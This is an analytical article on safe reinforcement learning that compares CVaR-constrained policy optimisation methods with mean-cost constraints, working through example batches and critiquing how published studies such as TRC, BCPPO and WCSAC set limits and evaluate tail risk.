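CPO and its CVaR relatives solve a small optimisation problem at each update. Let s be the proposed change to the network's parameters, g the gradient of the return, c the current violation and b the gradient of the constrained quantity. The problem is

$$\max_s\ g^\top s\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^\top s\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12 s^\top H s\le\delta,$$

where H measures how quickly a change in parameters changes the policy's behaviour and δ is the size of the trust region. For CPO on the first batch, c is −6, so the update may pursue reward as long as it raises the estimated mean cost by no more than 6. With d' = 10, c is +9, and the update has to bring the mean down. A CVaR method keeps this machinery and replaces c and b.

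TRC gets its c and b from two learned cost critics, which are networks that predict what will follow from a given state. One predicts the discounted cost still to come, V, and the other predicts the square of that cost, S. The second critic can learn one step at a time because a squared sum expands. If the current step costs c and the discounted remainder is G, then

$$(c+\gamma G)^2=c^2+2\gamma c\,G+\gamma^2G^2,$$

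so the training target is c² + 2γcV + γ²S, with both predictions taken at the next state. From the two critics Kim and Oh estimate the mean cost J_C and the mean squared cost J_S, and they constrain

$$J_C+k\sigma,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{J_S-J_C^2}.$$

Ignoring discounting, σ for the first batch is 27, so the surrogate is 19 + 1.755 × 27 = 66.4. This is well below the true CVaR of 100 because a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has a thinner tail than the batch. The surrogate is still far over the budget, so TRC would act on a batch that CPO with a limit of 25 would accept.

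TRC estimates how J_C and J_S would change under a new policy by weighting each sampled action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, as CPO does for the mean. It then approximates the return and the surrogate as linear near the current policy and solves the problem above. When no step meets the limit, TRC takes a recovery step as CPO does, but to reduce the CVaR surrogate. The trust region fixes the length of this step, so only the direction of b matters. With exact gradients on the two-level batch, recovery steps for the mean and the surrogate would be the same in expectation.

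Differentiating the surrogate shows what TRC adds to CPO:

$$\nabla(J_C+k\sigma)=\nabla J_C+\frac{k}{2\sigma}\,\nabla\sigma^2.$$

The first term lowers the mean. The second lowers the variance, so of two changes that reduce the mean equally, TRC prefers the one that makes costs steadier. As an episode weight, this comes to

$$f(C)=C+\frac{k}{2\sigma}(C-J_C)^2.$$

In the first batch, an ordinary episode has a weight of 12.6 and the costly one has a weight of 313, a ratio of about 25 instead of 10. Unlike CVaR itself, the squared term also penalises episodes with unusually low costs, so an episode with no cost has a weight of 11.7, slightly more than the 11.3 for an episode with a cost of 4.

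The second batch gives a fair comparison of all three weights. The table shows how much more weight each kind of episode gets than a cost-free one, before multiplying by λ.

| Episode cost | Mean cost | TRC surrogate | CVaR, η = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 30 | 23 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 280 | 700 |

Under a mean-cost constraint, an episode of cost 30 gets 30% as much pressure as the worst episode. It gets 8% as much under TRC and none under CVaR. TRC therefore shifts pressure towards the tail, but it does so through the variance, without singling out the worst tenth of episodes.

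*CVaR-Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Leng and colleagues, 2025) introduces CVaR-CPO, which, as Tangri and Calliess describe it, combines a trust region with a distributional cost critic. This critic predicts a range of possible future costs instead of their average, so the algorithm can estimate CVaR from the top of that range without assuming a bell curve. In Tangri and Calliess's implementation, CPO and CVaR-CPO have the same trust-region settings and differ only in how they construct c and b.

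*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* describes a distributional critic for an off-policy method. The critic takes a percentile as an extra input and predicts the cost at that percentile. At the 90th percentile, the loss counts a small underestimate nine times as much as an equally small overestimate, which pushes the prediction up to the level that only a tenth of outcomes exceed. Averaging predictions between the 90th and 100th percentiles gives the CVaR at α = 0.1.

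The same paper bounds how much a poor critic can distort the CVaR estimate. If the typical (root-mean-square) error of the predicted percentiles is e, the estimate is off by at most e/√α, or about 3.2e at α = 0.1. With an error of 2, the true CVaR could exceed the estimate by 6.3. To guarantee a budget of 25, the designer would then have to train with a CVaR limit of 18.7, so a CVaR method may need a tightened limit too. Keswani and colleagues derive this correction but leave it out of their experiments, arguing that the bound is a worst case and that their critic's error stayed small.

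### Is CVaR simply a stronger push?

The best argument that CVaR mainly adds caution is a theorem by Keswani and colleagues, which shows that at the same limit, CVaR always pushes λ up at least as hard as the mean does. On the first batch, the violation is −6 for the mean and +75 for CVaR, a gap of 81. A designer could get a similar push by lowering d' or letting λ change faster.

The theorem covers one update on one set of costs, so it doesn't show that the CVaR agent's λ stays higher throughout training. Once the stronger penalty has made the CVaR agent safer, its recent episodes have lower costs than the other agent's, and its λ can stop rising while the other agent's λ keeps rising.

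At least one published method uses CVaR only to set how cautious the agent is. *Residual Whole-Body Control for Contact-Aware Humanoid Loco-Manipulation with Phase-Conditioned Motion Priors* trains a humanoid robot with PPO and raises λ when estimated CVaR exceeds the limit. But it calls the CVaR gradient intractable and updates the policy with an ordinary expected-cost advantage instead. Once λ settles, the policy balances return against λ times its mean cost, as it would under PPO-Lagrangian with the limit set to that mean. In effect, the method uses CVaR to find a suitable d' during training. This could save a good deal of tuning, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer a steady policy to an erratic one with the same mean cost.

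An off-policy ablation by Keswani and colleagues is also consistent with the idea that CVaR constraints work by making the agent more cautious. They kept the limit fixed and narrowed the tail from all episodes to the worst 20%. Average cost during training fell, while returns stayed competitive. A larger multiplier λ would also lower average cost, but the tail fraction in their method affects both λ and the policy's own penalty, so the ablation can't separate their effects.

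A larger λ multiplies 30 and 100 by the same factor, so caution does not explain the second batch. Only a change in the weights can entirely remove the penalty on the episodes of cost 30. A method can strengthen the penalty, redistribute it across episodes, or do both.

A large λ also doesn't help if the penalty provides no useful learning signal. Tangri and Calliess found a clear example with CPPO on IcyLake, a four-by-four grid where the agent incurs a cost of 1 for each visit to an icy tile. They wanted at most 2% of episodes to exceed a cost of 5.5 and set CPPO's tail mass to match. In all 12 combinations of settings they tried, between 32% and 37% of episodes exceeded the limit, about the same as with unconstrained PPO (31%). Raising λ to its maximum made no difference. CVaR-CPO, which they did not tune, reduced the figure to 2.0% on the same task. Both methods constrained CVaR, so the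 constraint alone can't account for CPPO's failure. The more likely cause is that CPPO bases its policy updates on the few sampled episodes in the tail, which makes its estimates noisy.

### From episodes to single steps

The weights above apply to whole episodes, but an episode has 1,000 steps and most of them do no harm. CPPO penalizes every step equally, so in the episode of cost 100, it discourages the careful driving at the start as much as the move that took the robot into a hazard. Harmless steps also occur in good episodes, so their penalties average out over many batches, but any single update is imprecise.

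PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and TRC use critics to identify more precisely which actions caused the cost. A critic predicts the cost still to come from each state, and the algorithm penalises an action only to the extent that the outcome was worse than predicted. If an episode has a cost of 100 but the critic already predicted 100 because the layout was so cluttered, the robot's actions were no worse than usual, and the update barely penalises them. The 10-to-100 ratio in PPO-Lagrangian describes the weights before this correction.

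A tail penalty also makes it harder to assign blame step by step, because the harm done by a step depends on the rest of the episode. Suppose one in ten of the robot's visits to a junction belongs to an episode that will end above the threshold η. An extra unit of cost there adds 1/α = 10 to the CVaR penalty in that episode and nothing in the other nine. If the robot's observations don't indicate which kind of episode it is in, the update can only use the average over all ten visits, which is 1. A mean-cost penalty also adds 1 per unit of cost, so the two updates are the same at that junction.

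The cancellation is general, since by definition a fraction α of episodes lies above η and each is weighted by 1/α, so the average weight is 1. CVaR redistributes pressure only to the extent that the state helps predict whether an episode will fall in the tail. In a navigation task it often will, because a cluttered layout or a robot stuck in the middle of a hazard is a fair sign of a high-cost episode. But the current state may contain no trace of a cost incurred 500 steps ago and far away.

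The remedy is again to add the running total of cost to the state. Chow and colleagues do this in their actor-critic algorithm for CVaR, where both the policy and the critic take the running total as an input. The critic can then learn the tail penalty one step at a time, and the policy can respond to it. *Saute RL* (2022), a paper on a related method, points out that the original proof by Bäuerle and Ott covers minimising CVaR, not maximising reward under a CVaR limit, so it may still be an open question whether the step-by-step equations give the right answer for the constrained problem.

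TRC does not track the cost an episode has already accumulated, and its squared-cost critic covers only future cost. In an episode that has already accumulated cost y, a further cost of G adds 2yG + G² to the squared total, ignoring discounting. An action can change both terms by changing G, but the advantage TRC computes covers only G². Kim and Oh's derivation puts the effect on 2yG into a remainder, which the algorithm drops on the grounds that policies inside a trust region are close together. But this effect shrinks in proportion to the policy change, as do the terms TRC keeps, so a smaller trust region does not make it relatively less important. TRC therefore underestimates how much a late cost adds to the variance when the episode has already gone badly.

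Distributional critics can also misrepresent the tail by computing a separate CVaR for each state and averaging the results. Suppose half of all layouts are easy, with a cost of 20 in one episode out of ten, and half are hard, with a cost of 100 in one episode out of five. All other episodes cost nothing. The worst tenth of all episodes then consists entirely of 100s, so the CVaR is 100 and the easy layouts don't affect it. The separate CVaRs are 20 for easy layouts and 100 for hard ones, which average 60. A penalty on that average understates the risk and is partly driven by costs on the easy layouts. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* trains its policy on averaged state-level CVaRs, but it updates λ from the CVaR of complete recent episodes, so a critic that underestimates costs cannot by itself cause λ to fall.

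## What do comparisons at the same numerical limit show?

Published tests of CVaR constraints usually give every method the same numerical limit and compare the resulting policies, but the same limit is stricter for CVaR. If costs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, a mean-cost method can meet a limit of 25 with a mean of 25, while a CVaR method has to bring the mean down to about 7.5. The CVaR method will probably end up with a lighter tail and a lower return, but so would a mean-cost method trained to a limit of 7.5, which these tests usually don't include.

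### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a designer trains one policy with a CVaR limit and three with mean-cost limits, and gets these invented results:

| Training limit | Return | Realised mean cost | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at most 25 | 18 | 12 | 24 |
| Mean at most 25 | 24 | 25 | 60 |
| Mean at most 12 | 20 | 12 | 40 |
| Mean at most 6 | 15 | 6 | 24 |

The usual test compares the first two rows, where CVaR training reduces CVaR from 60 to 24 and return by 6. Lowering the mean-cost limit also reduces both, so this test can't show which method is better. The policy in the third row has the same mean cost as the CVaR policy but a much higher CVaR, so here the CVaR constraint did more than make the agent cautious. The last row matters most to the designer because it shows that, at a CVaR of 24, the mean-cost policy has a return of 15, compared with 18 for the CVaR policy.

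The two matched comparisons can give different results. If the last policy had a return of 18, the CVaR constraint would still have produced steadier costs at a mean of 12, but setting d' to 6 would have given the same return and the same tail.

Both methods should be tested at several settings, because neither reliably ends training at its limit. A CVaR method with a poor tail estimate might finish at 15 or 40 when its limit is 25, and one run at one setting can't show whether another setting would have done better. The methods should also use the same code and get the same amount of training and tuning. Otherwise, a difference in return may not be caused by the constraint.

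A sweep creates a smaller problem, because a designer who tries six limits and keeps the policy with the lowest estimated CVaR will tend to pick one whose estimate was low partly by chance. The designer can avoid this by choosing the limit on one set of episodes and reporting its results on a fresh set.

### How many evaluation episodes are enough?

CVaR takes more episodes to estimate than the mean. If costs are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the standard error over N episodes is σ/√N for the mean and about 1.93σ/√N for CVaR at α = 0.1, so estimating CVaR to the same precision takes roughly 3.7 times as many episodes.

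Rare disasters are harder to detect. A policy that incurs a cost of 100 in one episode out of twenty and nothing in the others has a true CVaR of 50 at α = 0.1, twice the budget of 25. The table gives the chance that this policy passes a CVaR test anyway.

| Evaluation episodes | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 20 | 36% |
| 100 | 12% |
| 1,000 | below 0.1% |

The policy passes a 20-episode evaluation if no disaster occurs, and a 100-episode evaluation if at most two occur. A few hundred episodes per policy is therefore a sensible minimum at α = 0.1, and a smaller tail mass requires more.

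Extra evaluation episodes don't make up for too few training runs. The same algorithm can learn quite different policies from different random seeds, so a thousand episodes from one policy measure that policy precisely but provide little information about the algorithm.

### 175 runs with an artificial cost

*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) compares seven methods, including CPPO, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, on five tasks. Each method was trained with five random seeds per task, for a total of 175 runs of about a million steps each. The proposed method, also called BCPPO, is PPO with a mean-cost multiplier and an added penalty on actions for which five separately trained critics give different estimates of future cost, so it is not a CVaR method.

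Hou and colleagues replaced the tasks' own safety costs with an artificial one meant to produce rare spikes, and they call this a controlled stress test. Each step incurs a small cost that grows with the size of the action, plus a further 5 or 10, depending on the task, whenever the magnitude of the agent's observation vector exceeds 15. This threshold has no physical meaning and marks a different event in each family of tasks.

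Costs are per step. On Goal1, a navigation task where each spike has a cost of 10, the limit of 0.65 allows spikes on about 6.5% of steps. CVaR is computed at α = 0.05. The table shows averages over the five seeds, along with the standard deviation of return.

| Task and limit | Method | Return | Mean cost | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal1, 0.65 | CPPO | 17.1 ± 6.4 | 0.021 | 0.053 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 18.8 ± 7.0 | 1.461 | 2.013 |
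| | CPO | 25.1 ± 1.9 | 1.117 | 1.695 |
| Push1, 0.65 | CPPO | 0.19 ± 0.94 | 0.128 | 0.284 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 0.41 ± 0.33 | 0.435 | 1.332 |
| | CPO | 0.31 ± 0.31 | 0.691 | 1.464 |
| Hopper, 0.0159 | CPPO | 607 ± 134 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 3,498 ± 118 | 0.089 | 0.099 |
| | CPO | 2,341 ± 1,353 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| Ant, 3.4 | CPPO | 910 ± 235 | 0.025 | 0.067 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 3,943 ± 647 | 0.480 | 0.540 |
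| | CPO | 4,574 ± 595 | 0.652 | 0.749 |

On Goal1, CPPO earned about as much as PPO-Lagrangian with one thirty-eighth of the CVaR. But PPO-Lagrangian's mean cost was more than twice its limit of 0.65, and CPO's was 1.7 times that limit. These results therefore don't show how well a mean-cost limit of 0.65 works when training enforces it, let alone a lower one.

CPPO's realised mean cost was only 3% of the limit. At α = 0.05, CVaR can be at most twenty times the mean, so any policy with a mean cost below 0.0325 is certain to meet a CVaR limit of 0.65. CPPO averaged 0.021, so it would have met the limit whatever the shape of its tail, and so would a mean-cost method with the same average. The same is true on Ant, where any mean below 0.17 guarantees meeting the limit and CPPO's mean was 0.025.

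On Goal1, CPPO also lowered the mean cost more than the tail. Its mean cost was 70 times lower than PPO-Lagrangian's, and its CVaR was 38 times lower. General caution would be enough to explain this pattern. The pattern doesn't rule out a specific effect on the tail, though, because the costs that remain in a very safe policy may be concentrated in a few episodes. Telling the two explanations apart would require a policy trained with a mean-cost limit that reached a similar mean cost, and the study has none on this task.

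Push1 comes closest to the textbook problem, because PPO-Lagrangian's mean cost was within the limit but its CVaR was twice the limit. CPPO kept both within the limit. The returns are too noisy to rank the two methods. CPPO's mean cost was also less than a third of PPO-Lagrangian's, so tightening PPO-Lagrangian's expected-cost limit might have closed the gap in CVaR.

The Hopper and Ant results seem to favour the mean-cost methods. On Hopper, CPO's average CVaR was just within the limit and its return was nearly four times CPPO's, although PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit more than fivefold. On Ant, both mean-cost methods were well within the limit on both measures and earned over four times as much as CPPO. If these results are taken literally, a designer could use an ordinary mean-cost method, without lowering its limit, and get a tail-safe policy with a far higher return.

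The tasks make this less impressive. On Hopper, the worst episodes had costs only about 10% to 15% above the average, so the mean and CVaR limits were nearly the same constraint. The Ant limit was so loose that a policy could meet it without accounting for cost, and PPO-Lagrangian's cost was about a seventh of the limit.

### How much of the gap comes from the code?

A more serious problem is that the methods ran on different software. Hou and colleagues wrote their own PPO code for BCPPO and CPPO, but ran PPO-Lagrangian and CPO from OmniSafe, an existing library. On Goal1, Hopper and Ant, their code made three passes over each batch of 1,024 steps, while OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian made 20 update iterations over batches of 2,048.

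The effect is visible on Ant. BCPPO's multiplier was above zero in only 0.1% of logged updates there, and when the multiplier is zero, the method is just PPO maximising reward. BCPPO therefore trained almost without a safety constraint, yet its return was 1,287, compared with 3,943 for the library's PPO-Lagrangian. The constraint was active too rarely to explain this threefold gap. CPPO used the same in-house code as BCPPO, so its low return on Ant is weak evidence that constraining the tail substantially reduces return.

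Hou and colleagues provide a better baseline in one of their ablations, which switches off BCPPO's disagreement penalty. This leaves a PPO method with a mean-cost multiplier, written in the same code as CPPO. They ran it on three tasks for 500,000 steps, half the length of the main runs.

| Task | Method | Return | Mean cost | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button1 | Library PPO-Lagrangian | 14.8 | 0.997 | 1.353 |
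| | In-house mean-cost PPO | 15.1 | 0.216 | 0.356 |
| | CPPO | 14.2 | 0.177 | 0.275 |
| Push1 | Library PPO-Lagrangian | 0.41 | 0.435 | 1.332 |
| | In-house mean-cost PPO | 0.80 | 0.305 | 0.550 |
| | CPPO | 0.19 | 0.128 | 0.284 |
| Hopper | Library PPO-Lagrangian | 3,498 | 0.089 | 0.099 |
| | In-house mean-cost PPO | 534 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| | CPPO | 607 | 0.008 | 0.009 |

Most of CPPO's apparent advantage disappears when it is compared with the in-house mean-cost method instead of the library's PPO-Lagrangian. On Button1, another navigation task, PPO-Lagrangian had nearly five times CPPO's CVaR, while the in-house method had 1.3 times CPPO's CVaR, a slightly higher return and a mean cost about a fifth higher. On Hopper, the two in-house methods performed almost identically. On Push1, CPPO's CVaR was still about half that of the mean-cost method, but the mean-cost method had a higher return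 and its CVaR varied a lot between seeds. Because training lengths were unequal, none of these comparisons is a clean test, but they suggest that the choice of code and multiplier settings mattered more than whether the constraint was on the mean or the tail.

The CPPO in this study also differs from the one Ying and colleagues designed. It multiplies the ordinary cost advantage by a constant in episodes at or above the tail threshold, however far they exceed it, and by zero in the rest. A navigation episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a batch of 1,024 steps contains about one complete episode, which automatically counts as the worst 5%. Unless the code pools episodes from several batches, this CPPO would treat nearly every episode as a tail episode, which would make it PPO-Lagrangian with a heavier weight on cost. The paper also applies the limit to the batch's mean cost when setting the Lagrange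 multiplier and describes no separate CVaR rule for CPPO, so this CPPO may never have trained against a CVaR limit.

Whichever method was better, the study's most useful result for a designer is how often policies met the limit on mean cost but exceeded it on CVaR. Across all seven methods, 18 of the 175 finished policies did so, or about one in ten, with a cost designed to produce spikes. Most combinations of method and task did not show this pattern.

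The true number could be higher. Hou and colleagues evaluated each policy on 20 episodes, and the worst 5% of 20 episodes is one episode, so their CVaR is the largest cost observed. If a policy costs 100 in one episode out of fifty and nothing otherwise, its true CVaR at α = 0.05 is 40, but an estimate from 20 episodes is zero about two times in three and 100 the rest of the time. They used the same 20 evaluation seeds for every method, which removes some of the noise from the comparisons but doesn't reveal high-cost episodes that those seeds don't produce.

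Hou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not retune the mean-cost methods or sweep their budgets. They claim only that no other method had both a higher average return and a lower average CVaR than BCPPO on any task.

### Changing only the tail fraction

An older off-policy study has a much cleaner design. *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) extends WCSAC, which constrains CVaR through a learned distribution of costs. With a Gaussian critic, WCSAC becomes SAC-Lagrangian at α = 1, so changing α alone turns a mean-cost method into a CVaR method. The paper also includes a version with a percentile critic, which doesn't assume that costs follow a Gaussian distribution.

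The experiments covered three navigation tasks, with ten training seeds and 1,000 evaluation episodes per method. The limit was 8 on StaticEnv, which has one hazard and one goal, and 25 on PointGoal and CarButton. The table shows how the results changed when α was lowered from 1 to 0.5, with CVaR measured over the worst half of episodes.

| Task | Critic | Return | Mean cost | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
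| StaticEnv | Gaussian | 0.75 → 0.66 | 8.0 → 6.2 | 13.4 → 7.3 |
| | Percentile | 0.46 → 0.40 | 7.8 → 5.1 | 9.6 → 7.2 |
| PointGoal | Gaussian | 23.1 → 19.5 | 40.4 → 37.2 | 61.2 → 38.3 |
| | Percentile | 15.5 → 9.2 | 23.4 → 20.8 | 28.7 → 22.6 |
| CarButton | Gaussian | 11.5 → 7.1 | 65.0 → 58.5 | 80.9 → 63.0 |
| | Percentile | 1.4 → 0.6 | 24.0 → 16.0 | 32.3 → 20.1 |

CVaR fell in all six comparisons, as it should under a stricter constraint, and so did return and mean cost. The Gaussian version on PointGoal stands out because its mean cost fell by only 3 while its CVaR fell by 23. A slightly lower mean-cost limit would be unlikely to reduce CVaR that much, so the CVaR constraint seems to have made costs less variable as well as lower.

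But the size of that drop is hard to believe. If the average is 37.2 and the worst half averages 38.3, the better half must average about 36. Almost every episode would then have had a cost between 30 and 40, even though the task's layout is random, and at most 8% could have stayed under 25. Yang and colleagues describe this agent as still producing "some unsafe trajectories", which suggests a much smaller share of unsafe episodes. The effect may well be in the right direction, but a designer shouldn't rely on its size.

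The Gaussian agents also missed their limits on PointGoal and CarButton at both settings. Their multipliers settled at small values while their actual costs were still far above the limits, which suggests that the critics underestimated cost and that the CVaR agent met its limit only by its critic's estimate.

With the percentile critic, the CVaR agents met their limits on all three tasks, but on PointGoal, CVaR fell by 21% and return by 40%. A tightened mean-cost limit could plausibly have done as well. The mean-cost version had a CVaR 1.23 times its mean. If that ratio held as costs fell, a realised mean of about 20.4 would have brought CVaR down to 25. PPO-Lagrangian, also tested in the paper, had a return of 17.8 and almost the same ratio, which gives a target mean of 20.3. The paper reports no runs at these lower means, so it is unknown whether either method would have kept a return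 above 9.2.

Using α = 0.5 also limits what we can conclude, because CVaR can then be at most twice the mean, compared with up to ten times at α = 0.1.

Yang and colleagues tested values of α as low as 0.1 in a toy problem called SpyGame, with 10,000 evaluation episodes per policy. A spy goes on 100 missions and chooses how much risk to take on each one, a number a between 0 and 1. The mission's cost is random, between 0.5a and 1.5a, and its random reward averages 0.25 + a + 0.25a². Total costs in this version are close to a bell curve, and CVaR stayed within the limit of 25 with both the Gaussian and the percentile critic. In a second version, spies who gather too little information retire early, so costs fall into two clusters. At α = 0.1, CVaR exceeded the limit with the Gaussian critic but not with the percentile critic. Lower values of α generally gave lower returns.

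The experiments varied α but kept the limit fixed. The first version is simple enough that we can calculate the effect of tightening a mean-cost limit instead. If the spy takes the same risk a on every mission, the total cost has a mean of 100a and a standard deviation of 2.9a. CVaR at α = 0.1 is then about 105a, only 5% above the mean, so a CVaR limit of 25 allows a to be at most 0.238. Among such policies, a mean-cost limit of 23.8 allows the same maximum risk.

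However, a mean-cost method can do better than taking the same risk every time. Because reward rises slightly faster than cost, the spy earns more at the same mean cost by choosing at random between no risk and maximum risk. Choosing at random also makes the total cost less predictable. To bring this strategy's CVaR down to 25, the designer would have to lower the mean-cost limit to about 17.9, which gives a total reward of about 47.4. A spy who takes the same risk every time earns 50.2 at the same CVaR. So a CVaR constraint has an advantage of about 6% here, provided the mean-cost method learns to choose at random and doesn't happen to spread the risky missions evenly.

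### PPO with a CVaR constraint

On-policy evidence from the same period is more limited. In an appendix to *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023) built a CVaR version of PPO and compared it with PPO-Lagrangian in two environments. They report that PPO-CVaR performed better and kept costs lower.

If PPO-CVaR's policy had both a higher return and a lower mean cost than PPO-Lagrangian's, the stricter constraint alone would not explain the higher return. PPO-Lagrangian's limit also permitted that policy, but PPO-Lagrangian did not find it, so the improvement would have to come from easier optimisation or luck in training. The improvement would still be useful to a practitioner, but the comparison covers return and average cost, not CVaR, so it doesn't show whether tail cost fell by more than mean cost.

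The CVaR version of SIM shows how similar a CVaR constraint and a tightened expected-cost limit can be. Hoang and colleagues state α = 0.5 for this version, which accepts an episode as safe if its cost plus about 0.8 standard deviations is within the limit. With their limit of 18 and a standard deviation of 5, an acceptable episode has a cost of at most 14. This is a tightened limit whose margin grows with the spread of recent costs. Elsewhere in the paper, they raised the mean-cost limit to 28 when training SIM's starting policy with PPO-Lagrangian, to collect more high-reward episodes.

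CPPO's original experiments had no safety cost and no mean-cost baseline. Ying and colleagues compared CPPO with three ordinary reward-maximising methods and PG-CMDP, an earlier CVaR method. They also tested the policies with a heavier or lighter robot and with noisy observations, and CPPO did particularly well on Swimmer and Hopper.

Their results allow a rough comparison between the effects of the constraint and the optimiser. PG-CMDP scored much like plain policy gradient, the oldest of the baselines. On Walker2d, a simulated walking task, these two older methods earned returns of 597 with CVaR and 629 without it, while the PPO versions earned 3,194 and 2,946. Moving to PPO multiplied return about fivefold, while adding CVaR changed it by less than 10%. When a study changes both at once, as many do, it is hard to attribute the results to CVaR.

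### Methods that use the tail without constraining CVaR

*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer method that controls costly episodes differently. It compares the costs of recent episodes with a reference distribution that describes acceptable behavior. The agent pursues reward while the two are close enough, and otherwise only reduces cost. *SteinGate* reports fewer and less severe violations during training than mean-cost and tail-modelling baselines, with competitive returns.

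SteinGate's safety check caps every episode's cost at the budget before making the comparison, so with a budget of 25, it treats episodes that cost 26 and 260 the same. The method therefore responds to how often the agent exceeds its budget, not by how much, and even a large improvement over a mean-cost baseline wouldn't show that a CVaR constraint is worth having.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to the question, perhaps without intending to. Their method, EVO, collects the episodes that cost more than average and fits a curve to the excess, using a family of distributions that statisticians developed for extreme events. It then takes a high percentile of that curve, q, and requires

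$$\mathbb{E}[C]+q\le d.$$

If q is 10 and d is 25, the policy has to bring its mean cost down to 15. The update works much like CPO's. It estimates how the mean cost will change and treats q as fixed until the next batch. EVO is therefore a mean-cost method with a tightened limit, d' = d − q, which it recalculates as the tail changes. The humanoid controller described earlier works in much the same way.

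Gao and colleagues trained EVO and CPO for ten million steps on Safety Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and six seeds. On the PointGoal1 task, CPO's average cost exceeded the limit, while EVO's soon fell below it and stayed there. Across the navigation tasks, EVO's returns were comparable to CPO's. They judged violations by average cost, not by CVaR. They also tested EVO with limits from 0 to 35 but compared it with CPO only at 25. Because EVO lowers its own mean-cost limit, its success supports tightening at least as much as it supports constraining the tail.

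One of their ablations is weak evidence that an adaptive margin may be better than a fixed one. When they replaced the fitted tail term with a constant quantile objective, the agent still met its limit but received less reward. If the constant acted as a fixed margin, this is close to the comparison a designer needs. But a constant that was too strict would have had the same effect, and only testing a range of constants could show whether the problem was the value they chose or the use of a fixed margin at all.

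## Did trust-region CVaR training beat CPO run at lower limits?

Kim and Oh tried lower mean-cost limits when they introduced TRC, a trust-region method that constrains a bell-curve estimate of CVaR. They gave TRC a CVaR limit of 0.025 per step at α = 0.125, which covers the worst eighth of episodes. They trained CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian with mean-cost limits of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.025 per step, and reported each method's best result. The figures below are per 1,000-step episode, which makes these limits 5, 10 and 25.

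All three simulated tasks are versions of the goal-and-hazards task, with eight hazards. The robots are a simple point robot, a car and a four-legged robot called doggo. Doggo is hard to train directly, so Kim and Oh first trained a separate controller to walk to a given position in an empty environment. The safe-RL agent then only had to choose the positions. Kim and Oh trained each method with five seeds per task.

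The agents trained on a smoothed cost, not on a count of unsafe steps. Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, use the same task and give the formula with its constants:

$$\text{cost of a step}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(0.2-x)}},$$

where x is the distance to the nearest hazard and 0.2 is the hazard's size. If x runs to the hazard's centre, a step costs 0.88 at the centre, 0.5 at the edge and 0.12 at a point 0.2 beyond the edge, so the agent also pays for near misses. For the finished policies, Kim and Oh counted the steps spent inside hazards, which they call constraint violations. They ranked the methods by a score, the return divided by one plus the number of violations.

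| Method | Score: point, car, doggo | Violations (CVaR): point | Car | Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRC | 12.9, 15.6, 11.1 | 3 (17) | 2 (16) | 4 (19) |
| CPO | 8.3, 12.9, 6.0 | 20 (58) | 11 (41) | 21 (56) |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 6.1, 4.2, – | 22 (60) | 23 (102) | – |
| WCSAC | −0.2, 5.6, 10.5 | 16 (167) | 3 (67) | 1 (9) |
| PG-CVaR | 0.0, −0.4, – | 26 (158) | 24 (135) | – |
| CPPO | −1.7, −1.2, – | 19 (124) | 6 (52) | – |

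TRC had the best score on all three simulated tasks and was the only method whose reported CVaR stayed below 25 on every one. Kim and Oh put its average advantage over the second-best method at 1.93 times, but this includes a 3.91-fold gap on a real robot, where they compared returns instead of scores. The average for the simulated tasks alone is 1.27. On doggo, the second-best method was WCSAC, another CVaR method.

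### Did TRC mainly make the agent more cautious?

On the point task, CPO had 6.7 times as many violations as TRC but only 3.4 times the CVaR. The ratios were 5.5 and 2.6 on the car task, and 5.3 and 2.9 on the doggo task. TRC therefore reduced violations by a larger factor than it reduced CVaR, and CPO with a lower mean-cost limit might have achieved much the same result.

A rough calculation shows what CPO's CVaR could have been if a lower limit had reduced its mean to TRC's. The reported CVaR is the mean plus 1.65 standard deviations, so CPO's standard deviation on the point task was about 23. Suppose the lower limit had left 15% of episodes with the original distribution of violations and the rest with none. The mean would then be 3, as for TRC, and the CVaR would be 22. If the lower limit had instead cut the violations in every episode by 85%, the CVaR would be about 9. TRC's 17 lies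 between these two estimates, and both estimates are below 25. The calculation doesn't estimate how much return CPO would have kept.

TRC's tail also looks safe largely because its mean was so low. At α = 0.125, CVaR can be at most eight times the mean, which gives 24 on the point task and 16 on the car task. Apart from rounding, any policy with those means would have met a limit of 25, whatever its worst episodes looked like. (On doggo the bound is 32, so there the shape of the distribution does matter.)

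Kim and Oh did not run CPO at a limit low enough for this guarantee, which applies at αd = 3.1 or below. Their lowest limit was 5, which allows a CVaR of up to 40. These limits apply to the smoothed, discounted training cost, so they don't translate exactly into counted violations.

The table probably doesn't contain a CPO policy that met the strictest cost limit, which was 5. Every step inside a hazard has a training cost of at least 0.5, so a policy's violation count can be at most twice its total training cost. A CPO policy that met a limit of 5 should therefore have no more than about 10 violations per 1,000 steps, at least if its costs are spread evenly over the episode. The reported CPO policies had 20, 11 and 21, so they either were trained with the looser limits or exceeded the strictest one.

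### How the best limit was chosen

Kim and Oh reported the best CPO result, apparently judged by the score, rather than the one that matched TRC's CVaR. The score is a poor guide to tail risk because the first violation lowers it more than the next 99 combined. An episode with a return of 20 scores 20 with no violations, 10 with one, 0.95 with 20 and 0.2 with 100.

If the score is calculated for each episode and then averaged, choosing a limit by it could easily mean choosing the less safe policy. Suppose two policies both earn a return of 20, but the first has no violations in 90% of its episodes and 100 in each of the others, while the second has two in every episode. The first scores 18 and the second 6.7, although their CVaRs at α = 0.125 are 80 and 2.

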